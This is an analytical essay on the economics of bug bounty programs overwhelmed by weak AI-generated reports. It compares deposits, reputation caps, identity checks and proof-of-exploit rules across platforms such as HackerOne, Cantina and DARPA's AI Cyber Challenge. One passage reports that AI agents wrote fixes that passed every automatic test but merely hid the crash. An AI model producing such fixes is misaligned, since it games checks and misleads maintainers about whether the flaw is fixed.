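The idea of a refundable charge comes from research on spam. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed an early version in *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004) and developed it in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). Under their "attention bond", a stranger who wants to send a message must deposit an amount set by the recipient, who reads the message and then decides whether to keep the money. People the recipient already knows write for free.

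The sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it, so a $78 deposit that the owner keeps half the time deters as much as a $39 deposit that the owner always keeps. Loder and colleagues argue that the sender should bear this cost because the sender knows what the message contains before the recipient has spent any time on it. A flat tax on messages makes no use of that knowledge and also applies to welcome mail.

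In their model, a bond can also do better than a filter that never makes a mistake. Suppose a message is worth $10 to the sender and reading it costs the recipient $3. A perfect filter blocks it, but if the sender pays the recipient $5 to read it, both gain. A bug bounty program could likewise charge companies that want verdicts on their reports. At $90 a report, the example program would recover its whole cost of checking, and a company that valued a verdict at more than $90 could keep sending reports.

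Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which Kraut and colleagues charged people to send e-mail. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, and a charge per message reduced volume more than a flat access fee. But recipients did not take the payment as a sign that a message was valuable.

E-mail users never widely adopted attention bonds. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that such a system would be "a non-stop source of fraud and scams". Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that hijacked computers might make the idea unworkable, presumably because a spammer could send messages from a stranger's machine at the stranger's expense. In a bounty program, the closest parallel would be a deposit paid with a stolen card. But a bond should be easier to run on a bounty platform, which handles far fewer messages than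 an e-mail network and already has accounts and payment systems.

Bram Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* (2026) proposes a deposit of about $100. Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, wrote it after engineers at his company had spent a great deal of time on false reports. He assumes that even people who send mostly bogus reports sometimes find real flaws. He would refund anyone who was at all earnest, even if mistaken. If that led to too many arguments about who was earnest, he would instead charge a fee that the program could return at its discretion.

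The effect of Cohen's $100 deposit depends on how often the owner refunds it for invalid reports. In the example program, the sending threshold is 2 percent if the owner keeps the deposits from 39 percent of invalid reports. If the owner keeps only 10 percent, the threshold falls to 0.6 percent, and many reports that are not worth checking still arrive. If the owner keeps the deposits from all invalid reports, the threshold rises to 4.9 percent.

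### Two charges in use

Cantina, a bug bounty platform used mainly for cryptocurrency software, lets each program decide whether to require a deposit. Its documentation gives $10 and $100 as examples but sets no standard amount. Cantina refunds the deposit if it confirms the report or rejects it as out of scope, and keeps the deposit if the report is "low-effort or AI-generated". Under an earlier version of the rules, *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, Cantina also kept deposits from repeat abusers and from finders who deliberately exaggerated a flaw's severity, for example by calling an informational issue critical.

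The rule on AI-generated reports could penalize honest finders, including people who use AI only to tidy up their English. The sender of a valid report should get a refund, but a mistaken report from a careful person who used AI could reasonably count as either an ordinary rejection or a forfeit. A clearer rule would depend on whether the sender could have found the error by following the report's own steps.

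The Ethereum Foundation supports Ethereum, a network that runs financial software and has its own currency, ether. It charges finders through a "burn", a payment of ether that nobody can recover or spend. According to its guidance for AI agents, the burn is small and nonrefundable. According to the submission form, the Foundation discards reports that are out of scope or lack a working demonstration, without replying to the sender. The lack of a verdict makes the program less useful to companies that want training data, but it also means that an honest beginner learns nothing from a rejection.

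| | Cantina | Ethereum Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the charge | Each program sets it; $10 and $100 are examples | "Small"; the rules give no figure |
| Valid report | Refund | No refund |
| Out-of-scope report | Refund | No refund and no reply |
| Low-effort report | Finder loses the deposit | No refund |
| Who receives the money | Cantina | Nobody |
| Means of payment | The payment company Stripe | Ether |

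The Foundation has not published the size of the burn, which the form fills in when a finder uses it. No public figures compare the number or quality of reports before and after the burn began. The form still warns of multi-day waits because of a large increase in reports, so the burn has not removed the queue, though it might be longer without the burn. Cantina's documentation gives no results for its deposits either.

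A small burn by itself is unlikely to screen out many weak reports, because the Ethereum Foundation offers up to $50,000 for a high-severity flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one. Someone who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 award expects to make $50 on average by sending a report, so a burn well below $50 would not stop them. The requirement for a working demonstration probably stops more weak reports than the burn does.

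### Owners who profit from rejecting reports

Cohen concedes that a scammer could announce a bounty for a fake project full of security holes, collect a charge from everyone who reported one and never pay them. A platform can make this harder by holding the deposits itself and requiring owners to set aside the bounty money in advance. Cointelegraph's *Immunefi launches on-chain bug bounties through ‘Vaults’ system* describes how owners on Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, place funds in an account controlled by software, where finders can see that the money exists.

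An owner with a full account can still refuse to pay, so finders also need a way to challenge that decision. Immunefi can remove a project that refuses to pay, and some of its listings offer arbitration as well as a vault. Finders who pay a charge directly to an unfamiliar website don't have these protections, but a fake program gains nothing if the charge is burned.

A deposit can tempt even honest owners to call a researcher's honest mistake worthless. In the example program, doing so earns the owner $39, whereas without a deposit the owner would have no financial reason to be harsh. The deposit barely changes the decision to reject a valid report, which already saves the owner $2,000. If the deposit were more than $90, the owner would make money by checking junk.

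The attention-bond model has a similar problem. Suppose messages are worth anything up to $100 to their senders, with every value equally likely, and the average message costs the recipient $20 more than it is worth to them. A $20 bond produces the greatest total benefit, but a recipient who always keeps the money earns most with a $60 bond, which deters many worthwhile messages.

Loder and colleagues suggest several reasons why a recipient might return the money anyway, including building a reputation for fairness and competing with other recipients for good senders. Both could apply to bug bounties, since finders can choose among many programs. But finders can compare programs on fairness only if platforms publish how often each one keeps deposits.

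Giving forfeited deposits to charity removes the owner's motive to reject reports in order to keep the deposits. Loder and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with this idea for e-mail, and a reader proposed it again in response to Cohen's post. It would cost the example program little, because most of the benefit of a deposit comes from the reports that people decide not to send. With a $39 deposit that every invalid report forfeits, careful finders would lose $6,240 a month, while the owner would gain $27,000 from no longer receiving the other reports. Oyama and colleagues note that at Cantina the platform keeps forfeited deposits. That also removes the program owner's motive, but it could create one for the platform if its own staff decide which reports forfeit their deposits.

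A neutral judge could also protect finders, though judging every dispute would cost too much. At $120 an hour, a half-hour review costs $60, which is more than the $39 at stake. Reviewing a random one in 20 forfeits would add an average of $3 per forfeit. That could be enough to discourage unfair decisions if the owner had to pay a large penalty for each one the judge overturned. Reviewing a disputed $2,000 bounty is much easier to justify.

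### Finders who cannot pay

Even a fair deposit is a risk for someone with little money. A careful finder who is right 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of being wrong on all of their first five reports, which would cost $195 if every invalid report forfeited a $39 deposit. A well-paid engineer could absorb that loss, but a student might not be able to, even though the student's reports are worth as much to the owner. Refunds for honest mistakes reduce this risk. A sponsor or an established finder could also pay a newcomer's deposit after reading the report.

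Other finders have the money but no way to send it. Oyama and colleagues point out that deposits are a greater burden for people without conventional banking. Cantina's earlier system accepted only USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, sent over Ethereum. Cantina has since moved to Stripe, which is easier for people with bank cards but may be harder for those without. The Ethereum Foundation's burn requires ether, which most people who study Ethereum's code presumably have or can get. A company that makes ordinary office software could not expect its finders to have ether or be able to get it.

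Sanctions law adds another difficulty. The Foundation cannot pay awards to people on sanctions lists or in sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it asks for proof of identity before paying anyone. Finders who do not want payment can stay anonymous, even if they direct an award to charity, so a finder in Iran could still report a flaw to a program that charges nothing. A deposit requires the program to take that person's money and perhaps return it, which may be illegal or impossible through an ordinary payment company. A burn should cause fewer problems because the owner never receives the money, although lawyers would still need to check it. An owner could also waive the charge for anyone who gives up the bounty in advance.

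### Flaws that go unreported

The most serious objection is that a charge might keep someone from reporting a real flaw. Oyama and colleagues emphasize that attackers pay none of these costs because they never use a bounty platform. A customer who notices a security problem and wants to help may also refuse to pay $39 to report it.

In the example program, careful finders supply 40 valid reports a month, each worth $4,050 to the owner after checking costs. The deposit gains the owner $27,000 a month by stopping weak reports. If it also drove away the careful finders behind seven of those 40 reports, about one in six, the loss would exceed the gain. Losing fewer reports could cancel the gain if they included the most serious flaws.

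One way to avoid this loss is to charge only newcomers. In the example program, each report from a finder who has been right 20 percent of the time is worth an expected $810 after the cost of checking it, so a deposit from that finder does little to protect the owner. The waiver has to end if the finder's accuracy drops, or a trusted account would become a free way to send junk. Newcomers would still have to pay, including the student who cannot spare $195.

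A free channel that pays no bounty would serve newcomers and helpful customers, and someone hoping for a quick $2,000 would have no reason to use it. The owner would have to consistently pay nothing for these reports, because if it often paid for them, people would start sending weak reports there. Some weak reports would arrive anyway from people who want credit or a verdict on their finding. The owner could read the free channel's reports after those that came with a deposit or fee, and give only brief replies.

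Some projects already offer a free way to report flaws. In 2026, Node.js closed its HackerOne form to newcomers without a track record on the platform and directed them to its security team on the chat service Slack (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*). TYPO3, which makes software for managing websites, ended its public bounty program in September 2026 after spending that year's budget, but its security team still reviews reports and credits the people who send them.

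Whether a charge is worth its risks depends partly on what the owner would do without it. Google froze its open-source bounties because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). If the example program had to choose between charging a deposit and closing, it would still gain $81,000 a month with a deposit that drove away half of its careful finders, whereas closing would leave it with only the flaws that people were willing to report for free.

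## Tying access and pay to a finder's record

Platforms let finders with good records send more reports, invite them to private programs and sometimes pay them more. A run of bad reports can end all of that, so these finders have something to lose even when reports are free to send. The future access and income they risk is a reputation stake. Unlike a deposit, it doesn't require a careful student to put up money in advance.

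Choosing finders carefully seems to help owners. Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) found that Bugcrowd programs that admit only selected finders performed better than programs open to everyone. Their data come from before the 2026 surge in reports.

### How much a record is worth

Suppose a finder's standing on a platform is worth *W* in future income, and the platform takes it away after about *n* bad reports. Each bad report then costs the finder roughly:

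*W* / *n*

In the example program, a $39 deposit was enough to stop reports that were not worth checking. With *n* = 10, a finder's standing would have to be worth about $390 to have the same effect. It took a deposit of more than $61 to get the finder to check a promising candidate before sending it, so the standing would have to be worth more than $610.

*W* includes only the income that depends on the record. A finder who earns $5,000 a year on one platform and could earn $4,700 by moving to another has $300 a year at stake. Offering proven finders better-paid work raises *W*. GitHub pays invited finders $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and everyone else $5,000, so an invitation is worth $15,000 a year to someone who finds one such flaw annually. If ten bad reports ended the invitation, each would cost the finder $1,500.

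A sender with a new account has almost nothing to lose. If opening another takes five minutes, and the sender's time is worth $120 an hour, *W* is $10 and each bad report costs the sender about $1. Platforms can't rely on a stake to deter unproven senders, so they limit how much work those senders can create. If a platform closes an account after ten bad reports, that account costs the example program at most $900.

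### Signal on HackerOne

HackerOne scores a finder's record by averaging the reputation points from their reports, which are +7 for a valid report, −5 for one marked "not applicable" and −10 for spam. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* explains that this average, called signal, leaves out duplicates, reports marked "informative" and reports that finders close themselves. A finder has no signal until more than three reports have closed.

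Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a program can set a minimum signal from −1.0 to 7.0, which HackerOne compares with the finder's signal over the last 365 days. If a share *a* of a finder's counted reports are valid and the rest are closed as "not applicable", the signal is 7*a* − 5(1 − *a*), or 12*a* − 5, so each minimum corresponds to a share of valid reports.

| Minimum signal | Share of counted reports that must be valid | HackerOne's description |
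|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | Excludes only consistently negative records |
| 0.0 | 42% | The long-standing default |
| 1.0 | 50% | A good starting point for new programs |
| 3.0 | 67% | For programs that want far fewer reports |
| 7.0 | 100% | Very restrictive, like anything above 3.0 |

The example program's careful finders are right 20 percent of the time and supply most of its profit, but if triage closed all their failures as "not applicable", their signal would be −2.6, too low for any of these settings. They would reach 1.0 only if triage closed three of every four failures as informative. Their access therefore depends heavily on which label triage gives an honest mistake. GitHub closes reports as "not applicable" if they fall in its published list of ineligible categories, such as missing security headers without a demonstrated attack, and warns finders that this may lower their signal.

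The label also determines *n*. At a minimum of 1.0, a finder needs one valid report for every "not applicable" one. Someone with ten valid reports and no failures in the past year keeps the same access through ten "not applicable" reports and drops below the minimum at the eleventh, or at the sixth if the reports are spam. A finder who sends 20 valid reports a year can therefore add 20 hopeless ones labeled "not applicable" without losing access, and one who plans to quit can send junk until their record falls below the minimum.

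Finders below a program's minimum, including newcomers, get three trial reports. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains that all programs whose minimum the finder doesn't meet share the same three, and that some programs accept no trial reports. After the third, the finder must wait up to 90 days. A valid report to any program immediately restores all three, even if that program doesn't pay for reports. A newcomer who is right 20 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one of three reports accepted. For the example program's weak finders, who are right 1.25 percent of the time, the chance is 4 percent.

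Trial reports separate the two groups fairly well, but they still block half of the careful newcomers for three months. A report closed as informative also uses up a trial report, though it doesn't lower the finder's signal. When GitHub announced a minimum signal for its public program in July 2026, it said newcomers would have four initial submissions. HackerOne has since put the number at three.

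Node.js, a volunteer project that maintains software for running JavaScript, has a stricter rule. It received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, which would take about 23 hours to check at 45 minutes each. In response, it began requiring a signal of at least 1.0. It exempted newcomers with no signal until February 19, 2026, when it moved them to Slack. Its *Security Reporting* instructions still included the minimum that summer. Node.js no longer pays bounties because the donation-funded program that supplied the money has paused, so reports there affect a finder's record but not their pay.

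### Caps, suspensions and withheld pay

Other platforms measure records differently. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* uses a finder's accuracy over 90 days, and Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* uses the last 20 reports. Code4rena runs contests in which finders search a project's code. Its *Signal metrics* describes a score equal to the share of a finder's high- and medium-severity reports that were valid, counting every result since March 2023.

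On Immunefi, newly registered finders can send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment, according to Oyama and colleagues. Immunefi tells newcomers that it limits how often they can report and bans people who open several accounts to get around the limit. Sherlock, which also ran code contests, didn't limit the number of reports but set conditions on payment. Under its *Meeting the Payout Criteria*, finders were paid only if they had at least two valid reports and at least 20 percent of their reports were valid.

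| Platform | New finder | Finder with a weak record | Proven finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, programs with a minimum signal | 3 trial reports, then a wait of up to 90 days | Same as a new finder | No cap |
| Bugcrowd | 1 report awaiting review; 6 a week | 6 a week if accuracy is below 50% | No cap |
| Intigriti | 2 open reports | 2 to 7 open reports | No cap at 80% valid |
| Immunefi | 1 report every 24 hours | Same until the first payment | The newcomer cap ends |
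| Code4rena | 1 report per contest, or 2 with verified identity and tax details | 2 or 10 if 20–40% valid | 10, or no cap with verification, at 40% valid |
| Sherlock | No pay until 2 reports are valid | No pay below 20% valid | Full pay |

The caps allow very different amounts of junk. A sender who never finds anything can send about 12 trial reports a year across HackerOne's restricted programs, 312 reports a year at Bugcrowd's weekly limit, and 365 at Immunefi's daily limit. At $90 each, checking them would cost about $1,100, $28,000 and $33,000 respectively. Few accounts would reach those totals on Bugcrowd or Immunefi, because both also suspend or ban people.

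Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that send weak reports in bulk. It also reviews any account with ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend it for 30 days if the finder relied on automation or AI without checking the results. A sender who is right 0.2 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of sending ten invalid reports in a row. The careful finder who is right 20 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance, and over a long career would have such a run about once every 42 reports. The review is important because a run like this can come from bad luck as well as carelessness.

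An Immunefi ban can cost a finder much more than future income, because a finder who breaks Immunefi's *Rules* may also forfeit existing reports and receive no payout. Someone with a $50,000 report awaiting payment has at least that much at stake, however short their record. Immunefi decides at its sole discretion, so a finder also has to trust it not to make a mistake.

A cap on open reports, unlike a weekly cap, lets finders send more when the owner triages faster. An Intigriti newcomer limited to two open reports can send about 73 a year if triage takes ten days and about 24 if it takes 30. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* set a limit of five open reports before Bugcrowd moved to the weekly limit for established accounts with low accuracy.

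Sherlock aimed its rule at people with many accounts. Suppose someone has 100 candidate reports, each with a 1 percent chance of being valid. Sending them all from one account would probably leave its valid share near 1 percent, far below the 20 percent needed to earn anything. Sending one from each of 100 accounts would also earn nothing, because no account would have the required two valid reports. Sherlock introduced the rule in July 2023 to replace a cash penalty for invalid reports, so finders no longer had to risk their own money.

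But the careful finder who is right 20 percent of the time is exactly at Sherlock's threshold, and bad luck could delay that finder's pay for months. Sherlock also calculated the valid share over every contest after the rule began, so an account with ten valid reports out of 100 would need 13 more valid ones in a row to reach 20 percent. Sherlock has since replaced its contests with what it calls an audit engine, and lists the payout rule among its deprecated pages.

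### Rewarding finders who check their own reports

Most of these rules punish bad reports without considering how hard it is for each finder to avoid them. In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags used a model to compare existing rules, such as a minimum accuracy, with a reward for validating reports. A minimum accuracy holds every finder to the same standard, though some can check their work more easily than others. The researchers concluded that their reward could be more efficient because each finder would do the amount of checking that suited them.

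Suppose two finders in the example program have many AI-generated candidates, each with a 5 percent chance of being real. The first finder can check a candidate for $60, while the second has no test machine and would spend $150. The owner can check a report for $90, so it is cheapest if the first finder checks their own candidates and the owner checks the second finder's.

If the owner requires 50 percent accuracy, both finders have to check their candidates. The first still expects to make about $40 per candidate, but the second would spend $150 to earn an expected $100, so the second leaves. The owner loses an expected $135 for each candidate the second finder no longer sends.

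Suppose the owner drops the threshold and adds a bonus to each valid report from a finder with high accuracy. Checking lowers the first finder's profit by $58 per candidate, and only one candidate in 20 is real, so the bonus has to be about $1,160 to make up for this. The owner saves more than that, $1,710 in checking costs for each valid report. The second finder ignores the bonus and keeps sending unchecked candidates, which the owner still profits from reading. But the owner also pays the bonus to finders who would have checked their reports anyway.

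### New, borrowed and padded records

Banning an account does little if the sender can open another. To send 1,000 trial reports at three per account, the automated pipeline would need 334 accounts, which software could create quickly if a platform asked only for an e-mail address. Bugcrowd received many weak reports from new or rotating accounts, and in May 2026 it began requiring proof of identity from anyone reporting to its managed bounty programs. It left its unpaid programs open to everyone so that newcomers could still build a record.

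HackerOne's *ID Verification* sets a similar rule for all of its paid programs. Each person can verify one profile, using a physical identity document, and must renew the verification every year. Bugbop's *Identity Verification* describes how a smaller platform can catch second accounts without keeping the documents. It stores one-way codes, one derived from the document number and another from the person's name and date of birth, and compares them with the codes of later applicants. If the checks work, a ban applies to the person and not just the account, so even a newcomer risks losing any future earnings on the platform.

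Identity checks also keep out some honest people. HackerOne requires finders to be at least 18, although minors can ask for another way to verify. It makes no exceptions for documents that its verification company doesn't support. Finders who need to stay anonymous can report only to its unpaid programs.

A banned sender might still use someone else's account. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who pays another person to complete verification, and the name on the account must match the tax form. Bugbop requires the bank account or wallet to match as well. None of this stops a verified finder from sending a stranger's reports and passing on the money. The finder would want at least *W* / *n* for each bad report, so renting an account costs about the same as the original stake. But a finder who is about to leave the field might charge very little, because their record no longer has any value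 to them.

Finders can also build records from trivial flaws, since HackerOne gives 7 points for any valid report, whatever its severity. By Yu's figures for WordPress plugins, finding and confirming a flaw costs $80 to $140. If valid reports cost that much on HackerOne, producing them just to send junk would lose money, because each one offsets a single bad report at a minimum signal of 1.0, and a report with a 1 percent chance of success earns $18 on average. Producing them to get into private programs could still be worthwhile.

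Owners can guard against this by giving more weight to severe findings. HackerOne publishes a second score, impact, which averages the points a finder earns from bounties. A bounty well above the program's usual payment earns more points than a small one. GitHub admits finders to its invitation-only program after one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. Cantina adds five points for a confirmed high-severity finding and subtracts three for a rejected one.

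### Serious flaws that a cap would delay

Any of these rules works worst when a finder discovers a critical flaw after reaching a limit. Apple faced this problem after June 2026, when it limited how many new reports one researcher could have open at once. According to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026), Apple did not disclose the limit, and researchers who reached it reportedly had to wait 30 days.

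The security company Bynario told the Financial Times that the limit held up dozens of its reports, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). The reports included a chain of exploits that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple told the newspaper that researchers could "easily request an increase to that limit at any time", according to 9to5Mac, which adds that Apple was in contact with Bynario after the article. One of the flaws Bynario found the previous year had led to a patch. The limit ignored finders' records, so it delayed a proven finder even though researchers could request an increase.

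An emergency route should let a finder submit a potentially critical report without waiting for permission. Suppose that learning of a critical flaw in time saves the example program's owner $200,000. Spending $90 to check a report is then worthwhile if the chance that it is right exceeds 1 in 2,200. Even if the route brought in 300 reports a month and the owner checked every one in full, the checks would cost $27,000 a month, and catching one critical flaw every seven months would cover that.

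People would soon call every report critical, so the route needs its own limit. A platform that verifies identity could give each person one emergency report and allow another only if the flaw turned out to be serious. The Node.js Slack channel is a simpler version, which probably works because the project pays no bounties.

Newcomers with less urgent flaws could ask a proven finder to vouch for their report. HackerOne's rules for collaboration come close to this. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, everyone named on a report gains or loses the full points for its outcome and a share of the points for its bounty, so an established finder who co-signs a newcomer's report puts their own record at risk.

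Suppose the voucher gets 20 percent of a $2,000 bounty, spends $30 worth of time reading the report and loses $39 worth of standing if the report fails. A report with a 20 percent chance of success earns the voucher an expected $80 and costs about $61. A report with a 1.25 percent chance earns an expected $5 and costs about $69. The voucher would want to sign only the first, which would screen out the second before the owner reads either. However, the newcomer must show an unreported flaw to a stranger who could claim it, and friends could vouch for each other's reports without reading them.

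A record from another platform is safer evidence because nobody has to see the flaw. Code4rena lets finders ranked in the top 50 on Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi apply for the same limits as its own proven finders during their first three contests. They must post the request from the GitHub account linked to their profile on the other platform, which makes it harder to claim someone else's ranking. At most 150 people qualify automatically, though Code4rena considers other achievements case by case. Extending this to ordinary finders would be difficult while platforms count validity so differently. If platforms shared bad records too, a mistake on one would count against a finder on all of them.

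### When triage gets a verdict wrong

A single wrong verdict can restrict a finder's access. Someone with six valid reports and five "not applicable" ones in a year has a signal of 1.55 and can report freely to programs with a minimum of 1.0. If triage had wrongly marked one of the six as "not applicable", the signal would be 0.45, and the finder would be limited to trial reports again. HackerOne stops counting both the mistake and the valid reports after 365 days, so someone who takes a year off returns as a newcomer.

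Software now makes many of these decisions. Lee reports that AI agents process almost half of HackerOne's volume, closing reports that are clearly spam, duplicate, informative or not applicable. On these simpler verdicts, Lee finds that the agents match or beat human analysts. If the finder comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews the report. This is an easy way to contest a verdict, provided the finder knows about it and the reviewer is willing to change the verdict.

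Code4rena decides how often finders can appeal a judge's decision based on whether they have verified their identity and how many of their past reports were valid. Unverified finders cannot comment on a decision, verified newcomers get one comment per contest, and verified finders with at least 40 percent valid reports can comment as often as they like. The rule protects judges from endless arguments, but newcomers need appeals most, because one wrong verdict affects a record of three reports far more than a record of 100.

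An owner could instead have a second person review any verdict that would push a finder below the minimum. In the example program, a half-hour review costs $60, and each report from a careful finder is worth an expected $810 after checking costs. The reviews therefore pay for themselves if at least one in 13 leads to a report from a careful finder that would otherwise have gone unsent.

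## Requiring proof that the flaw can be exploited

An owner can require proof of exploit, which is evidence, usually something an engineer can run, that the reported flaw has the claimed effect. This is evidence about the report itself, whereas a finder's record only helps the owner guess whether the next report will be right. Requiring proof makes the finder do part of the checking, and sometimes lets the owner replace an engineer's judgment with an automatic test.

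In the example program, the finder whose AI-generated candidate has a 5 percent chance of being real makes more by sending it unchecked than by testing it first. If the program closes every report that lacks a working proof, an unchecked report earns nothing, so the finder tests first. The owner then receives one proven report instead of 20 unproven ones. A deposit of more than $61 has the same effect. Both rules have the drawback that finders won't test candidates with less than a 3 percent chance of being real.

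Requiring proof works only if false proofs fail. If an AI model can write a convincing fake for $3, the cost of sending a report rises only from $2 to $5, and a report with a 0.25 percent chance of being right is still worth sending.

### What each kind of proof settles

Written steps are the weakest proof. They prove nothing until an engineer follows them, and the sender can invent any part of them, including screenshots and server logs, or copy them from someone else. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a report that triagers closed as spam because it reused a demonstration from an earlier public report.

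A script saves the engineer from interpreting the steps. For the invoice flaw, it would log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and print the result. But that output alone doesn't prove the flaw exists, because the script could be querying its own imitation of the shop's server that leaves out the check on who is asking. The engineer therefore has to read the script, and then run it somewhere safe in case it is malicious.

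For some flaws, the finder can send just the input that triggers them, such as a malformed image file. This works for programs in languages such as C, which can read or write outside the memory they have reserved. The owner runs its own copy of the software on the input with a memory checker, a tool that stops the program when such an error happens and records where. The finder therefore has no script to fake. The crash could still be misleading if it happens only in a test program that uses the software in a way no real user could, and it doesn't show that an attacker could do anything useful with the error. A memory checker also can't detect the invoice flaw, because the server runs normally while it sends the wrong invoice.

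Another method is to hide a secret in a system and pay whoever reads it. Google (2021) invited finders to connect to a test system called kCTF, gain full control of it and read a secret string, known as a flag. Google later moved flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to a separate program called kernelCTF, which paid up to $133,337 per submission (*Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions*, Google, 2023). A third program, kvmCTF, uses a flag to test attacks on the software that keeps virtual machines apart, and its top reward is $250,000, according to SecurityWeek.

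An AI model can't guess a random flag, but a sender could get it from another finder or reach it through a flaw other than the one reported. Google therefore also collects the source code of each kernelCTF exploit and reruns it automatically.

Ordinary companies could do the same on a small scale. The shop could create a test customer account and put a random code in one of its invoices. A finder who quotes the code has read that invoice, and a program can confirm this in a second without exposing any real customer's data. A second code, visible only after logging in to the account, would prove that the chain that resets passwords works. The finder would still have to explain the steps so that the shop could fix the flaw.

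The most complete proof is a full attack on a realistic copy of the system, which also shows whether the system's other defenses stop the attack. But a finder who builds the copy can choose its settings. In a copy of the shop with the login switched off, a stranger could read any invoice even if the real shop were secure. The owner should therefore supply the copy or specify how to build it.

### Ethereum's and GitHub's rules

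The Ethereum Foundation specifies in detail what proof a finder must provide. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs, called clients, that must all agree on who owns what. For most flaws, the finder can choose between two kinds of proof. In the first, the finder uses a tool called Kurtosis to start a small private network of clients on their own machine, triggers the flaw and shows the result. The second is a state test, which runs a transaction from a defined starting point so that a reviewer can see whether clients reach different results.

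The Foundation's rules for proofs exclude the easiest ways to make a false claim look true. It doesn't accept unit tests alone, because a unit test calls one piece of a program in isolation and can show that a function mishandles bad data even if the rest of the network would never let that data through. Finders also can't start from an impossible state, such as a network with no validators, the participants who approve transactions. For flaws in how the network processes transactions, they have to derive the starting state from the real network.

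A different rule applies to flaws in Ethereum's compilers, which translate programs into the code that the network runs. The finder sends source code that a compiler translates wrongly and names a compiler version that translates it correctly. The reviewer compiles the code with both versions and compares the results without needing a network.

The Foundation tells reviewers to check scope, severity and the type of proof before running anything. These checks need only reading, so a report with the wrong kind of proof takes up little of a reviewer's time. Finders have to keep the test network minimal and include the exact commands.

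GitHub covers a much wider range of software and has a more general rule. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and it treats reports that only describe an effect as incomplete. It accepts findings made with AI on the same terms as any others, provided the finder has checked them. But GitHub doesn't specify the test environment, so its engineers still have to judge whether each demonstration is realistic.

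Asking for proof was not enough for GitHub or Google. GitHub added its minimum signal two months after it began asking. Google complained in March of invented bugs and low-impact reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). That month it began to require stronger proof for some rewards in its open-source program (Martin, 2026, *Google stopped paying for tails*), but it still froze the bounties in October. Since the requirement covered only some rewards, the freeze is weak evidence against requiring proof for all of them.

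### Automatic checks in the AI Cyber Challenge

The US defense research agency DARPA went furthest in automating the checking of proofs. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching C and Java software without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how it tested their findings.

A system proved a flaw by sending an input and naming the test program that should receive it, the memory checker to use and the type of processor. DARPA's server confirmed that the submission was complete, built the software and replayed the input. The crash had to happen reliably and come from a flaw in the software, not just in the test program. People could audit the results afterwards. An input that didn't reproduce a crash lowered the team's accuracy score, but a duplicate did not.

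Even systems designed for these rules submitted proofs that failed. *SoK*, an analysis of the results by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), found that most teams' proofs were right more than 80 percent of the time, but one team's were right only 61.8 percent of the time.

Replaying an input only once can also reject valid proofs. DARPA ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems tried each input once and threw away proofs of a flaw that crashed the software only on the second run. If a flaw appears in one run out of ten, a single replay would miss it 90 percent of the time, but 100 replays almost never would.

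Replaying proofs doesn't remove duplicates either. After one team's scheduling computer crashed, its system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. DARPA grouped proofs partly by where the software crashed and partly by whether the same fix stopped them. Any software owner can use the second test by rerunning waiting proofs after each fix to see which have stopped working. Grouping by crash location alone is risky because it can merge separate flaws. Several teams' systems failed to distinguish five flaws in one function that differed only by line number.

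DARPA also gave the teams 13 written warnings about possible flaws, without proofs, and asked which were correct. Eight were. Two teams that relied on an AI model's judgment got ten and nine right, only slightly better than the eight they would have got by calling every warning correct. Three others relied mainly on matching warnings to crashes their systems had already produced. Two of these made no mistakes but judged only eight warnings between them, and the third judged eight and got two wrong. None of the three could use this method to show that a warning was false, because failing to find a crash doesn't prove that there isn't one.

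A fix can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, which is a risk for owners who accept fixes as proof. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write fixes for the competition's flaws. Of the fixes that passed every test, experts judged 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. Some merely hid the crash. A fix that maintainers have reviewed and adopted is much stronger evidence, and Google accepted fixes as proof when a project had already adopted them, but the review adds to maintainers' work.

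### What automatic replay could save

Suppose the example program requires a proof that a machine can replay, 800 of the 1,000 monthly reports fail the replay, and an engineer needs five minutes to read the result of each failure. Engineers still spend 45 minutes on each of the other 200, which consist of the 50 valid reports, which they have to rate for severity, and 150 that the machine can't settle. If half of the 800 pass instead because their demonstrations are faked or trivial, engineers have to check another 400 reports in full.

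| | No replay | Replay stops 800 reports | Replay stops 400 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that take 45 minutes | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Reports that take 5 minutes | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Engineers' time | 750 hours | 217 hours | 483 hours |
| Cost of checking | $90,000 | $26,000 | $58,000 |
| Owner's gain after checking | $135,000 | $199,000 | $167,000 |

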